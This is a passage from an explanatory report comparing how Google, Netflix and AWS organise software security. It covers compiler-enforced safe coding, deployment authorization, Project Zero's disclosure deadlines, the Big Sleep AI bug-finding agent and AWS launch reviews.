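The search term comes from the web address, so an attacker can send a customer a link whose "search term" is an image tag with a script attached. The first attempt would run that script on the shop's page. The second uses the approved function but gives it ordinary text, so the types don't match. The third compiles, and the sanitiser removes the script before the page displays the text. No specialist read the code, and the developer didn't need to know about cross-site scripting, because the compiler tries to suggest a fix along with the error.

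A query library built the same way would prevent the shop's database-injection flaw, because code that joined the customer's text to a command would not compile.

### Who handles the exceptions

Some code cannot do its job with the safe functions alone. Its developers ask for an exemption, and members of the central team take turns reviewing these requests. The reviewer first confirms that no safe function would work, then checks whether the code is structured so that people can be confident it is secure, and may ask for changes. If the reviewer approves, the team adds the file to a central list that the compiler reads.

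Wang and colleagues counted an average of fewer than eight exemption requests a week between October 2018 and February 2019. Google's engineers submitted about 10,000 changes a week involving JavaScript, the main language of web pages. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take more than 40 full-time specialists. Eight exemption requests would take one person a day, even at an hour each. After an initial publicity campaign ended, developers' questions averaged about one a week.

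Google made the checks mandatory for all its JavaScript in early 2018. Applying them to old code at once would have broken many products' builds, so the team exempted existing violations automatically. Some product teams then rewrote their old code, and others waited for it to be replaced in the normal course of work. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of more than a million files had any exemption.

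Product teams write, test and repair all the code, while a small group decides which functions those teams may use and who gets an exception. Few firms in Black Duck's surveys require even the use of approved security features.

### Results for whole classes of flaw

In the year before adopting the method, one of Google's most actively developed web applications had ten reported flaws of the type that Wang and colleagues studied. It had two in the year of adoption and one in the year after. These numbers are small, and they come from a team that volunteered early and followed the rules strictly.

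Across the company, these flaws made up a steadily smaller share of the high-priority reports from outsiders after early 2018, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other security measures may have contributed. The more persuasive evidence is that old, exempted code accounted for a growing share of the flaws outsiders still found, even as the amount of that code shrank. If new code had been just as likely to contain these flaws, the old code's share should have fallen.

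Google's engineers later helped turn the method into a web standard called Trusted Types (Kotowicz, 2021, *Trusted Types*). The browser enforces the rule while the page is running, so the standard covers cases that the compiler misses. According to PortSwigger's *Internal deployment has nullified elusive, complex threat since 2019*, engineers found no more flaws of this type in the Google applications that had adopted the standard, including Google Contacts. *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types* (Guðmundsson, 2021) cites an analysis of Google's bug bounty reports, which found that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of such flaws.

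*Secure by Design* (Dworken and Weichselbaum, 2025) makes the claim that covers the longest period. It reports that the number of Google's web services grew substantially over a decade, to hundreds or several thousand depending on how one counts, while the number of critical web vulnerabilities fell. Google is describing its own products, and several defences changed over those years, but more services would normally mean more vulnerabilities.

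Google has had less success with memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. *Secure by Design* (Rebert and Kern, 2024) reports that these bugs are still widespread at Google and elsewhere, half a century after they were first described. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them, but a firm with a lot of older code has to rewrite it or accept the risk. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), every participant agreed that such languages could help. The report also notes that adopting languages or frameworks that rule out whole classes of flaw can be expensive and hard to justify to senior leaders. A product team with a deadline is even less likely to pay for the change, which is one argument for a central budget.

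### Binary Authorization for Borg

In addition to safe coding, which controls what developers can write, Google has a system that controls which programs can run. Software called Borg starts and manages programs across Google's data centres, and Binary Authorization for Borg checks each program before it starts. Google (2019) announced the system as a protection against insiders. Without it, an employee acting alone, or a thief with an employee's password, might run an unreviewed program and use it to copy customers' data.

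Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the default requirements, which cover much of what a careful human approver would want to know.

| An approver's question | What Google's system requires |
|---|---|
| Did a second engineer review the code? | The program comes from a specified place in the code repository, where changes generally need another engineer's approval |
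| Does this program match the reviewed code? | A signed record from an isolated build system lists the sources and a digital fingerprint of the result |
| Did somebody change the settings at the last moment? | Settings go through the same review as code |
| Can investigators find the source later? | Google keeps the readable source for at least 18 months |

Every program on Borg runs under an identity and needs a cryptographic certificate to prove that identity to the databases it uses. When an employee asks Borg to start a program, Borg's central controller checks the program's record against the policy for that service. If the record doesn't meet the policy, the controller won't issue the certificate or start the program, even if the employee has permission to run that service.

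Microsoft's Final Security Review seems to have relied on staff obeying the rule against unsigned releases, whereas at Google an unapproved program normally doesn't start. Staff used to check by hand that Google's financial reporting systems met legal requirements. Many of those checks are now automatic, which has let the compliance team cover more services.

Several groups make the decisions behind the checks. Google requires every service on Borg to have a policy, but the service's owners write it, and another engineer has to review any change to it. Services that don't handle sensitive data may have a looser policy or run without the check. Others need an approved exception for this, though Google doesn't say who approves it.

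In an emergency, a developer can override the check immediately, without the central security team's prior approval, by giving a written reason. The system notifies that team and the service's owners of every override and logs a reference to a snapshot of the code. It also rechecks running programs at least once a day.

The system confirms that a review took place, but it can't detect whether the reviewer read the code carefully. It also doesn't assess whether a new product is ready for customers, which Amazon Web Services has people do in a launch review. It replaces the part of an approver's job that involves checking records, which software does more reliably than a tired person.

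Google found the system easier to introduce because most teams already shared one repository, one review process and one deployment system. It still asked for volunteers before making anything compulsory, then named an accountable owner in each product team. Google reported that finding those owners affected the rollout's success more than anything else.

### Netflix's paved road

Netflix's recruitment page describes its security work as building guardrails rather than "gates that would limit speed and innovation". The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes the application security team's early method in *A Pragmatic Approach for Internal Security Partnerships*, its summary of a talk by Netflix employees Scott Behrens and Esha Kanekar. At first, the team picked an application, found a batch of bugs and sent the engineering manager a report. The bugs often stayed unfixed, and relations with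 developers became adversarial.

The team then put much of its effort into what Netflix calls the paved road, a set of recommended libraries, tools and self-service applications that developers were supposed to adopt because they made the work easier. Besides being hardened against attack, the standard login library is easy to debug and keeps useful logs of who is using an application.

Patrick Thomas, a Netflix security engineer, gives the best example of a tool replacing an approver. In his 2022 conference talk, *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale*, he recalls that developers of software for Netflix's studios faced too many security requirements, and that checklists made this worse. But reliable login reduced the risk of a whole application at once. Once Netflix built login and other protections into its shared infrastructure, a team could go from an empty project to a working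 application on the public internet in under ten minutes, usually without manual security review. *The Show Must Go On*, Netflix's own account, quoted by Hasnain, says this saved developers days or weeks on each application, and that they did not necessarily care that the original reason for it was security.

Teams that decline the paved road can still release their software. In a talk published by InfoQ, a member of Netflix's security team compares how Netflix treats these teams to a firebreak. Teams that want unusually broad permissions work in separate cloud accounts, so that a mistake or break-in does less damage. A few controls were mandatory. In 2018, McPeak, another Netflix security engineer, described a system that removed applications' unused permissions without any effort from developers.

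Netflix's central security team grew even as it gave developers self-service tools. Behrens saw the company's security staff grow from a handful of people to well over 100 in 11 years, according to Semgrep's *Clint Collabs* (2024). Jason Chan, who led the team until 2021, attributed about 60% of its growth to hiring and 40% to absorbing other teams, in Heavybit's *Developer Empathy with Jason Chan of Netflix*. Some growth was inevitable because Netflix changed from a DVD rental service into a film and television producer over the same period.

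### What Netflix kept by hand

The application security team kept the work that required knowledge of a particular part of the business. It assigned a security contact to each engineering group where the risk was high. Such a group might run 100 to 200 applications. The contact and colleagues studied how the applications worked together and decided which needed a penetration test or a closer look at the design. Six to twelve security subteams had each been sending developers "high priority" requests. The application security team merged these into one ranked list and met with each group every two weeks or every month to follow up on it.

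The talk also reviewed all the critical flaws from the previous three years. Wider use of the paved road's login controls could have made 20% of them less severe. Scanning for known flaws in outside components could have prevented or detected 12%. Neither automation nor self-service tools would have found another 32%, and Netflix used that figure to justify keeping the partnerships. tl;dr sec's summary doesn't classify the rest.

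The 20% roughly measures the coverage lost by letting teams decline, although some of those applications may have lacked the login controls because they were old. Netflix also spent only a third of its bug bounty budget, which it had based on industry norms, but that could mean there were fewer flaws or fewer people looking for them.

Thomas warns that the optional approach "might not work well" if the security team still gets the blame when a team that declined the paved road is breached. Better tools will not fix this. Google's central list at least shows who approved an exception. An optional tool also has to appeal to developers, and Thomas lists a secure data storage service that failed because it did not solve the problem they had.

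### Coverage and exceptions

A reasonable objection is that a central tool protects only the code it covers, and attackers will succeed through its exceptions. Google's figures support this, since old, exempted code produced a growing share of the remaining flaws. The compiler also bans only functions that somebody has identified as dangerous. Wang and colleagues concede that they can't list every undocumented browser behaviour, and finding new kinds of attack takes researchers such as those in Google's Project Zero. Wang and colleagues also show how a developer can get past the check in two lines by mislabelling a value, and they rely on human reviewers to notice such odd-looking code. Open-source software is another gap, because Google often can't apply its review rules to every change that outsiders make to it.

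A shared tool can also spread a mistake, as Microsoft's identity libraries did in 2023.

The best reply is that Google knows where its exceptions are, so it can count the exempted files, track the number as it falls and send specialists to those that remain. Manual review also leaves gaps, but nobody records which lines a hurried reviewer skipped. Netflix knew less about its exceptions. Its team said it had limited visibility into applications off the paved road, and it was building a full inventory of applications partly to find them.

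This reply works for flaws that a simple rule can describe. It does little for the 32% of Netflix's critical flaws that automation would have missed, or for a badly conceived feature whose code all compiles. Wang and colleagues say the method takes the least work where code review is mandatory, all code sits in one repository, named owners must approve changes to certain files and everyone uses the same build system. A company made up of acquisitions, each with its own tools, would have to standardise them first or negotiate with every division.

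Participants in the *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* meeting raised a risk that would develop more slowly. They thought developer education very important, but one questioned whether developers should still be aware of solved problems such as database injection. If frameworks handle such problems, most developers have no reason to study them. The people who write the frameworks and review the exceptions must still understand them thoroughly, so expertise would become concentrated in the central group.

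### Code that AI systems write

Google's compiler checks work on machine-written code without changes, because they depend on which functions a program uses, not on who wrote it. A central group could therefore cover far more code without hiring in proportion. But exemption requests would still increase, to about 80 a week if there were ten times as much code and the 2018 rate held.

Checks that rely on a second engineer are more vulnerable to AI automation. If one AI tool writes a change and another approves it, somebody has to decide whether that counts as a review under the deployment policy. Google already makes a similar decision for experimental machine-learning code. It says this code is poorly suited to human review before deployment because developers change it repeatedly, so it uses "alternative controls" to compensate. Product teams could choose their own AI reviewer, but if each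 team also decided when that reviewer's approval was enough, the deployment check would no longer guarantee the same thing across the company.

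## Google's Project Zero and offensive research

Google's compiler checks block only functions already identified as dangerous, and they don't cover other companies' software. In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team of full-time researchers who look for unknown flaws in any widely used software, including Google's own and its rivals'. The name refers to zero-days, flaws that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has had time to fix them. The team was new, so it isn't an example of a function that a central group kept. Individual employees had been doing this research alongside their ordinary jobs, which makes Project Zero a rare case of security work moving into a central team.

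### Why Google wanted a separate team

Evans (2014), who announced Project Zero and was recruiting for it, wrote that attackers were using zero-days against human rights activists and for industrial espionage. Google's part-time research had already helped uncover Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software that much of the web relied on. The new researchers would do such work full-time, could study any software that many people depended on, and would file every bug in a public database. Google also had a commercial interest, which Evans did not mention. People reach its services through other companies' phones and operating systems, and an attacker who controls a phone can read the email on it however well Google has written its own code.

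A single team could also hold every vendor to the same deadline for disclosing flaws. Project Zero (2019) explains that Google's researchers had for over a decade let vendors decide when to publish a flaw. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Scattered part-time researchers would have struggled to hold a company like Microsoft to a deadline.

Project Zero mostly examines software that people already use. It gives vendors a deadline to fix the flaws it finds and makes its findings public, whereas the results of a pre-release penetration test go to the system's owner, who decides what to do about them. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, wrote that its direction depends almost entirely on what individual researchers choose to study.

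### From an audio decoder to the phone's kernel

In May 2026 Project Zero demonstrated an attack that takes over Google's Pixel 10 phone without its owner touching anything. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the attack needed two flaws. The first, in a Dolby audio decoder, gave the attacker a way into the phone. The second, in the driver for the phone's video-processing chip, let an ordinary program write directly into the kernel's memory and so take full control.

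Project Zero reported the Dolby flaw on 27 June 2025, with a deadline of 25 September. A month after the report, the flaw appeared in the team's first public table, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), which gave the vendor, the product and the dates but no technical details. Dolby fixed the flaw in 83 days, a week before the deadline. Meanwhile, the researchers had built an attack on the older Pixel 9. While adapting it to the Pixel 10, which had new hardware protections against this kind of attack, they found the driver flaw.

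They reported that flaw to the Android team in November 2025, and Google patched it in February, 71 days later by Hackaday's count. Project Zero's table for 2025 lists one matching Pixel 10 flaw, which the team reported on 24 November and Google fixed 73 days later. Under the rules at the time, the technical details could come out 30 days after the fix, in early March.

Google's phone division met the deadline, but the researcher who wrote up the attack drew a mixed lesson from it, according to Hackaday's summary. The researcher suggested that the Android team had not responded to the Pixel 9 report by looking for similar bugs in its newer phones, as one might have hoped. Project Zero can find a flaw and set a disclosure deadline, but it can't make a product team search for similar flaws.

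### How the deadline changed

Project Zero began by giving vendors 90 days to fix a bug before it published the details. By February 2015, vendors had fixed 154 of the bugs it reported, 85% of them within the deadline (Google, 2015). The team then added a 14-day grace period for vendors whose fix was nearly ready. In one earlier case, a vendor's monthly update had been due two days after the deadline.

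Until 2020, Project Zero usually published the details of a flaw as soon as a fix was released. Willis (2020) set out a new policy of publishing 90 days after the flaw was reported, however early the fix arrived. He wanted vendors to use the remaining time to repair the underlying cause, because some had been patching only the exact case in the report, which let attackers revive an exploit with small changes. Fixing a flaw early would also give users longer to install the update before the details became public.

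Vendors did not speed up noticeably, and they kept complaining that vulnerability details came out before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore gave vendors 90 days to write a fix and users another 30 to install it, the "90+30" rule (Willis, 2021). Willis expected to shorten these periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the 90+30 rule stayed in force until November 2026.

The July 2025 change addressed an earlier delay, when the maker of a chip or decoder may have a fix ready but the phone makers that use the part have not yet added it to their own updates. Willis announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would tell the public it had done so. Those phone makers would then know to ask their supplier about the flaw.

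On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days and the grace period. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) attributes the change to large language models, which help attackers find the same flaws sooner and turn a published patch into a working attack almost at once. She argues that withholding details for a month therefore protects nobody and may give users false comfort. The team now publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

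The table applies each rule to two flaws, one that the vendor fixes on day 47 and one on day 83. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* uses the same two cases as examples.

| Rule | Details of the day-47 flaw | Details of the day-83 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: on the fix, or day 90 if sooner | About day 47 | About day 83 |
| 2020: always day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 2021: 30 days after the fix | Day 77 | Day 113 |
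| November 2026: always day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| February 2027: always day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60, with no fix for 23 days |
| January 2028: always day 30 | Day 30, with no fix for 17 days | Day 30, with no fix for 53 days |

For a vendor that fixes flaws within 60 days, the November 2026 rule is more generous than the previous one, but the pressure starts in 2027.

Project Zero's disclosure deadline still has a few exceptions. A separate Google policy has set a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using. Hardware flaws may get extra time, as did the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which stayed secret for 216 days. By July 2025 Google had extended the deadline for 10 of 2,103 flaws.

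### How fast vendors fix flaws

Schoen published the most detailed figures, for flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021 and vendors had since fixed.

| Vendor | Fixed flaws | Average days to fix | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 87% |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 76% |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 95% |
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 96% |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 43% |
| All vendors | 346 | 61 | 84% |

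The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Schoen suspects that Microsoft was slow partly because it releases updates monthly, which makes a fixed deadline harder to meet. He warns that the samples are small and that a change in what researchers chose to study could move the averages as much as a change in vendors' habits.

Vendors know that Project Zero's reports are reliable and that it will publish, so they may deal with these reports before others. The figures show only how vendors respond to Project Zero, and an unknown researcher may wait much longer.

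From the team's start to July 2025, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before publication. That rate alone can't prove that deadlines made vendors faster, because there is no comparable group of vendors without deadlines. The team's best evidence is that one unnamed vendor responded 40% faster over seven years to bugs in the same product, and that another doubled how often it issued security updates.

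Developers of open-source browsers took longer to release fixes than to write them. Chrome's developers took about five days to write a fix and 25 more to release it to users. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's browser, the figures were 12 and 61 days. While users waited for the release, anyone could read the fix in the public source code. That delay was already a risk in 2021, and it becomes far more dangerous if software can turn a fix into an attack within hours.

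### What vendors object to

The oldest objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw gives it to criminals. Project Zero has replied that one flaw is usually only part of an attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. It also pointed out that few flaws reach the deadline unfixed and that vendors usually patch those few soon afterwards.

The team's own account of AI weakens this reply. If attackers can work out an exploit from a patch almost immediately, they can presumably do the same from a detailed report, and shorter deadlines will probably leave more flaws unfixed on the day of publication. The argument for publishing then depends on attackers finding the same flaws independently, and there is some evidence that they do. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug bounty now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.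 Some of that increase must come from more reports overall, and the reporters are not criminals, but it suggests that people with similar tools find similar bugs.

Before the 2026 change, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. The vendors feared that an immediate cut to the deadline would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also feared that they would have to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones from other people, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages. This gives vendors time to adapt, but it does little to keep Project Zero's bugs from displacing more serious ones, a problem that gets worse as the deadline shortens. Project Zero's older answer to that problem was that other researchers should set deadlines too. Anthropic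 has since cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

However, if everybody sets deadlines, someone still has to find time to do the work. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, warned that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". But Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. Both may be right, since the schedule suits Apple and Microsoft, which can hire more engineers, much better than it suits volunteers who maintain a free image library.

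### Google's own overdue flaws

Although Google pays Project Zero, the team says it doesn't treat Google leniently. Other Google staff normally don't get to see its reports on outside software early, and it reports flaws in Google products through the same procedure that an outside researcher would use. The team admits that this can make things "a little awkward at the office".

Better evidence comes from Project Zero's live table of reports for 2026, last updated on 3 November. It listed six flaws that were still unfixed after their deadlines. Five were Google's, four in Pixel phones and one in Android, and their fixes were between six weeks and four and a half months overdue. The sixth was Samsung's, and its fix was two days overdue. Chrome's engineers had closed three reports on their JavaScript engine in 12, 21 and 58 days, so the delays seem to come from the phone side of Google.

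The table also shows that Project Zero sent Google 14 reports in 2026, of which 11 had been resolved or were overdue by November. Six of those 11 were not resolved within 90 days, compared with only three of the 52 comparable reports to other companies. Publishing these figures is further evidence that Project Zero is not trying to flatter its employer.

The comparison could change quickly, because ten reports to Apple were due on 23 November. The team plans to update the table weekly, but that day it was still dated 3 November.

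The table can't show everything that independence requires. It would have no row for a Google product that a manager had persuaded researchers to leave alone. It also doesn't show who the team answers to or whether a vice-president would have to approve an extension. It gives no reasons for the Pixel delays, which might come from difficult fixes or from neglect.

The delay in fixing the Pixel flaws suggests that Project Zero has little power over Google's product divisions. It reported two of the flaws on 17 March, and more than seven months later Google had fixed neither, even though they were publicly listed. The team's independence can limit its influence. If its researchers get no special treatment as insiders, they have the same tools as an outsider, chiefly the deadline and Google's embarrassment at missing it.

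### Big Sleep

Since 2024 Project Zero has worked with Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, on Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for flaws in source code. The agent is a language model that can use tools to browse code and run programs under a debugger. Project Zero (2024) describes the first real flaw Big Sleep found, which was in SQLite, a database engine built into many programs.

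The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones, and gave the agent the description and code of each remaining change. They asked it to look for related bugs that nobody had fixed. They chose this task, called variant analysis, because attackers often exploit bugs similar to old ones, and because a known bug gives a model a concrete starting point.

In the successful run, the agent first guessed from one change that SQLite might mishandle certain search conditions. It ran the test that came with the change, which failed because a component was missing. It then picked a built-in table instead, called `generate_series`, and eventually crashed the program with this query:

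```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

SQLite numbers ordinary columns from zero but uses −1 for the row number. One function subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a list. For the row number, that position was −2, so the program wrote to memory in front of the list and corrupted an address that it needed next. An attacker could probably have exploited the bug. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the bug reached an official release.

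Fuzzing, the usual automated method, had missed the bug. The standard set-ups either left out the component or used an older version of the function, and the researchers fuzzed the code for 150 hours of processor time without finding the bug. They said that a fuzzer written for the particular target would probably have done at least as well as the agent.

Google's later claims for Big Sleep are larger and harder to check. In July 2025 the company said the agent had found another SQLite flaw. Only attackers had known about the flaw, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's threat intelligence staff contributed to the discovery, so the agent did not work from source code alone. The company refused to give details of how it had foiled the planned attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical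 Vulnerability*. The following month Google listed 20 more vulnerabilities the agent had found, including some in the media programs FFmpeg and ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*.

By late 2026 the effect on the team's output was clear. Silvanovich wrote that the team was finding several flaws a week in targets where it had once found a few a year. The public tables support her account: Project Zero reported 16 flaws between August and October 2025 and 64 in the same months of 2026. Apple received 43 of the 64, nearly all in code that handles images, including 14 on a single day in August. The rise is real but concentrated, and it would look smaller if the researchers had chosen a more secure target. The tables also don't show which tool found each flaw, and Big Sleep has a separate list.

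The volume also changed how the team works with vendors. Researchers used to exchange several messages about a single bug to agree on whether the vendor had fixed it. Silvanovich says this became unmanageable, which is one reason publication no longer depends on whether a bug has been fixed. AI made flaws easier to find, and the shortage is now of people to judge reports and repair code.

### Reasons to keep the researchers apart

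The usual argument for a separate team, that few people can do this work, is weaker than it was in 2014. Evans offered recruits the chance to do research they loved "in the open and without distraction", which a product team with a release schedule could not easily match. But the researchers who ran the SQLite experiment said the agent seemed to know more about SQLite than they did. A product team with a good agent may soon find many flaws that once needed a specialist, though someone still has to choose targets and recognise when a report is wrong.

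Freedom from release dates is a stronger reason. The attack on the Pixel 10 grew out of work on the Pixel 9 and on a Dolby component that both phones used. A tester whose job was to approve one phone would have had no reason to continue after it shipped, or to study other companies' software, as Facebook set up Red Team X to do.

Project Zero's credibility outside Google depends most directly on its place in the organization. Apple and Microsoft have to accept deadlines from a competitor, and they are more likely to do so if Google's own phones appear in the same table. If the researchers worked for the head of Android, that person would decide whether to publish Android flaws that had missed the deadline for a fix.

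Fewer than a quarter of the firms in the latest BSIMM survey have any attack research group, and very few of those could afford to pay experts to study whatever interests them. Most firms don't need to, because Project Zero publishes its results, and anyone who uses an iPhone or SQLite benefits when the maker fixes a flaw Project Zero found. But this helps only with very widely used software. Nobody at Google is likely to examine a regional bank's payment system, so the bank still needs penetration testers.

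AI may make offensive research affordable for more firms, and so change what a separate team is for. An agent found the SQLite flaw by reading recent changes before a release. A firm could run such an agent on every change as a shared tool, much as it runs a scanner now, and product teams would handle the results. Researchers would then spend more time on attacks that cross several products, like the one on the Pixel 10, where no single team sees all the parts.

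## Release approval at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, storage and other online services, says its security reviewers can stop a launch. Project Zero lacks that power at Google, where it can embarrass the phone division but can't stop a phone from shipping. AWS also makes product teams responsible for the security of what they build. Adam Selipsky, a former chief executive, called them "100% owners" of it in AWS's *The CEO's Role in Security Leadership*. Nearly all the evidence on how this works comes from AWS employees addressing customers, and they have a reason to make the process sound strict.

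### What the review covers

At AWS, a central application security engineer must review every new service, feature, vendor application or piece of hardware before launch, according to AWS's *How AWS built the Security Guardians program* (August 2023). Other Amazon businesses don't require this. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said in AWS's *Right-Sizing Security Across Amazon Businesses* (2025) that reviewing everything takes "literally thousands of security engineers", which the rest of the company had not been able to afford.

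In 2019 Bill Shinn, from the office of AWS's chief information security officer, told Data Center Knowledge that a review included threat modelling, static analysis, dynamic analysis (which tests a program while it runs) and canaries. At AWS a canary is a small program that keeps making requests that a live service should refuse, and raises an alarm if one succeeds. Product teams usually write their own threat models because they know the design best. A team that returns with a significant change gets the same security engineers as before, so it doesn't have to explain the product again.

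In the 2024 post *How the unique culture of security at AWS makes a difference*, Chris Betz, then AWS's chief information security officer, wrote that the central team supplies the threat-modelling tools, code scanners, design reviews and penetration tests, and carries out the final review. AWS doesn't say whether every small feature gets a penetration test.

### Security Guardians

Security Guardians, AWS's version of security champions, are volunteers. A Guardian helps start the threat model, makes sure the team builds the protections it calls for, and takes part in testing. Before the team submits its work for review, the Guardian checks that the design documents, threat model and scan results are complete and that the product is ready for a penetration test.

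AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership* reports that Guardians spend an average of 3.5 hours a month on the role, plus about four hours on each review. A Guardian with one review a month would therefore spend roughly 5% of their working time on security. In return, AWS offers training, belts in four colours, and a quarterly newsletter to senior leaders about what their Guardians have done.

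Not every team seems to have a Guardian. Betz described Guardians in each small team, but Shinn said in AWS's *No Such Thing as "Done"* that "most" service teams have security engineers or Guardians as they grow.

AWS recommends a similar programme to its customers, provided the security team still reviews and validates the product teams' decisions. Its guidance, *SEC11-BP08 Build a program that embeds security ownership in workload teams*, rates the risk of not having one as low. That makes sense if AWS sees Guardians mainly as a way to speed up reviews, and the review itself as the safeguard. AWS gave product teams much of the preparation but kept the final decision on releases with its central security team.

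### One launch from design to release

Suppose a team that runs an online file store wants to let customers create links that anyone can use to download a particular file for a week. The table follows this invented feature through the steps AWS describes.

| Step | Who does it | Embedded or central |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the threat model | Product team and Guardian | Embedded |
| Go through the threat model | Guardian and a central security engineer | Both |
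| Write, scan and correct the code | Product team | Embedded, with central tools |
| Check that the submission is complete | Guardian | Embedded |
| Penetration test | Central security team | Central |
| Repair what the test finds | Product team | Embedded |
| Confirm the repair and decide on launch | Central application security engineer | Central |
| Measure the canaries after launch | Central security team | Central |

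The Guardian's draft lists two threats: strangers might guess a link, or a link might keep working past its one-week limit. The security engineer adds a threat the team missed, that someone could alter a valid link to open another customer's file. The team adds a check, and the scanners find nothing. The day before launch, a penetration tester changes one number in a link and downloads another customer's tax return, a flaw that will take two weeks to fix.

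In AWS's *Who Owns What?*, an interviewer asked Laura Grit, a senior AWS engineer, about almost exactly this situation. She replied that the team fixes any flaw that needs fixing, then explains the risk and the reason for the delay to the executives. After launch, a canary would keep trying altered links to make sure the check still worked.

AWS divides emergency work in much the same way. When a severe flaw appeared in Log4j, a widely used logging component, central scans showed which machines had it and which teams ran them. A few engineers tested the repair instructions first, so that unclear wording would not slow everyone else down. The security organisation then helped send urgent tickets and tracked progress, while the product teams did the patching.

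### Do Guardians make the difference?

AWS reports that reviews involving a Guardian produced 22.5% fewer medium- and high-severity findings and took about 26.9% less time. It doesn't publish the number of reviews, the period they covered or the underlying totals, and it doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences between the teams.

Teams with Guardians may have differed substantially from other teams before the programme began. AWS recruited its first Guardians from people its reviewers already knew were interested in security. If teams with such people had averaged six findings per review before the programme, and other teams eight, a comparison of the two groups would show 25% fewer findings even if the Guardians changed nothing. However, AWS suggests that customers might begin with the teams whose products carry the highest risk. If AWS did so itself, the comparison would understate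 what Guardians achieve. A fairer test would introduce Guardians to some teams earlier than others and compare each team's reviews before and after.

AWS says reviews produce fewer findings because Guardians get problems fixed before the review starts, which is likely to be at least partly right. But a reviewer might also look less closely at a submission from a colleague with a black belt, which would reduce the findings and shorten the review. Counting the flaws found after launch would help to separate the two explanations.

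Some of the time saved may have moved from central engineers to Guardians. If the 26.9% refers to central engineers' hours, and each review takes a Guardian four hours, the programme reduces total work only where a review used to take more than about 15 hours. AWS may accept this exchange anyway, because it finds security engineers much harder to hire than developers. At best, cutting the time per review by 26.9% lets the same staff handle 37% more reviews. AWS says its product teams always grow faster than its security team, so growth would eventually use up that extra capacity.

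### Veto, signature or record

Release authority can take three forms, and the file-sharing link shows how they differ:

- With a veto, the launch waits two weeks, because nothing ships until the security reviewer agrees.
- With a required signature that an executive can override, the reviewer refuses to sign, but the head of the storage business can accept the risk and launch tomorrow.
- With a record of exceptions, the team launches tomorrow, and somebody logs the flaw, the person who accepted it and a date for the repair.

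No reviewer's veto is absolute, because a chief executive can overrule anyone in the company. A veto should be judged by whether the people who gain from the launch can overrule the reviewer. Microsoft's Final Security Review required a signature, but executives could override it on appeal. Sign-off in the BSIMM surveys gives the central security group less power because the risk owner signs.

AWS describes something close to a veto. Betz wrote that the reviewer can make a "go or no-go decision" on every release. *Security at AWS*, an older post, states that new services don't launch with known security issues unresolved. The 2023 post calls reviews "required and non-negotiable", but this requires only that a review take place, and doesn't make its verdict final.

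None of these accounts names anyone who hears appeals, but disputes could be raised at several meetings. According to the older post, the chief information security officer meets service owners every week about application security. AWS's chief executive also holds a weekly security meeting, which Selipsky said covers the top two or three issues with the teams responsible. Amazon's chief executive reviews security every quarter, and a board committee deals only with security, according to AWS's *Adapting Security Practices to the New Threat Landscape* (2025). Since the security team reports directly to AWS's chief executive, the head of a single service presumably can't overrule it alone. AWS's chief executive, who is also responsible for its revenue, could overrule it.

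Other remarks by AWS leaders suggest more bargaining than the word "veto" implies. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer, said in AWS's *Raising the Bar for Security at AWS and Beyond* that the central team acts as more of an auditor, and that a service that never ships "delights zero customers". He wants engineers to propose several ways forward instead of declaring that nothing can be done. He also considers some risks acceptable, so someone must decide which known problems can ship, and presumably records the decision. Schmidt told Fortune (2023) that he considers saying "no" a failure in security, and that chief executives should judge their security teams by how much they speed things up. In 2019, product teams also rated their dealings with the security team, including whether the process was free of friction. Reviewers judged this way have some reason to approve releases, although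 Betz insists that releasing something unready would be the bigger failure.

AWS reviewers appear to have a veto over individual product teams, but outsiders can't tell whether it would hold against a determined senior executive. The older post says that blocking a launch is "very rarely required" because security staff work with product teams from the start. Such rare use could mean that the veto works well or that it has lapsed. A documented case of a reviewer stopping a launch that a senior executive wanted would be better evidence than any of these statements. AWS also doesn't describe a technical barrier, like Google's deployment check, that would keep an unapproved service from starting.

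### Delay and formality

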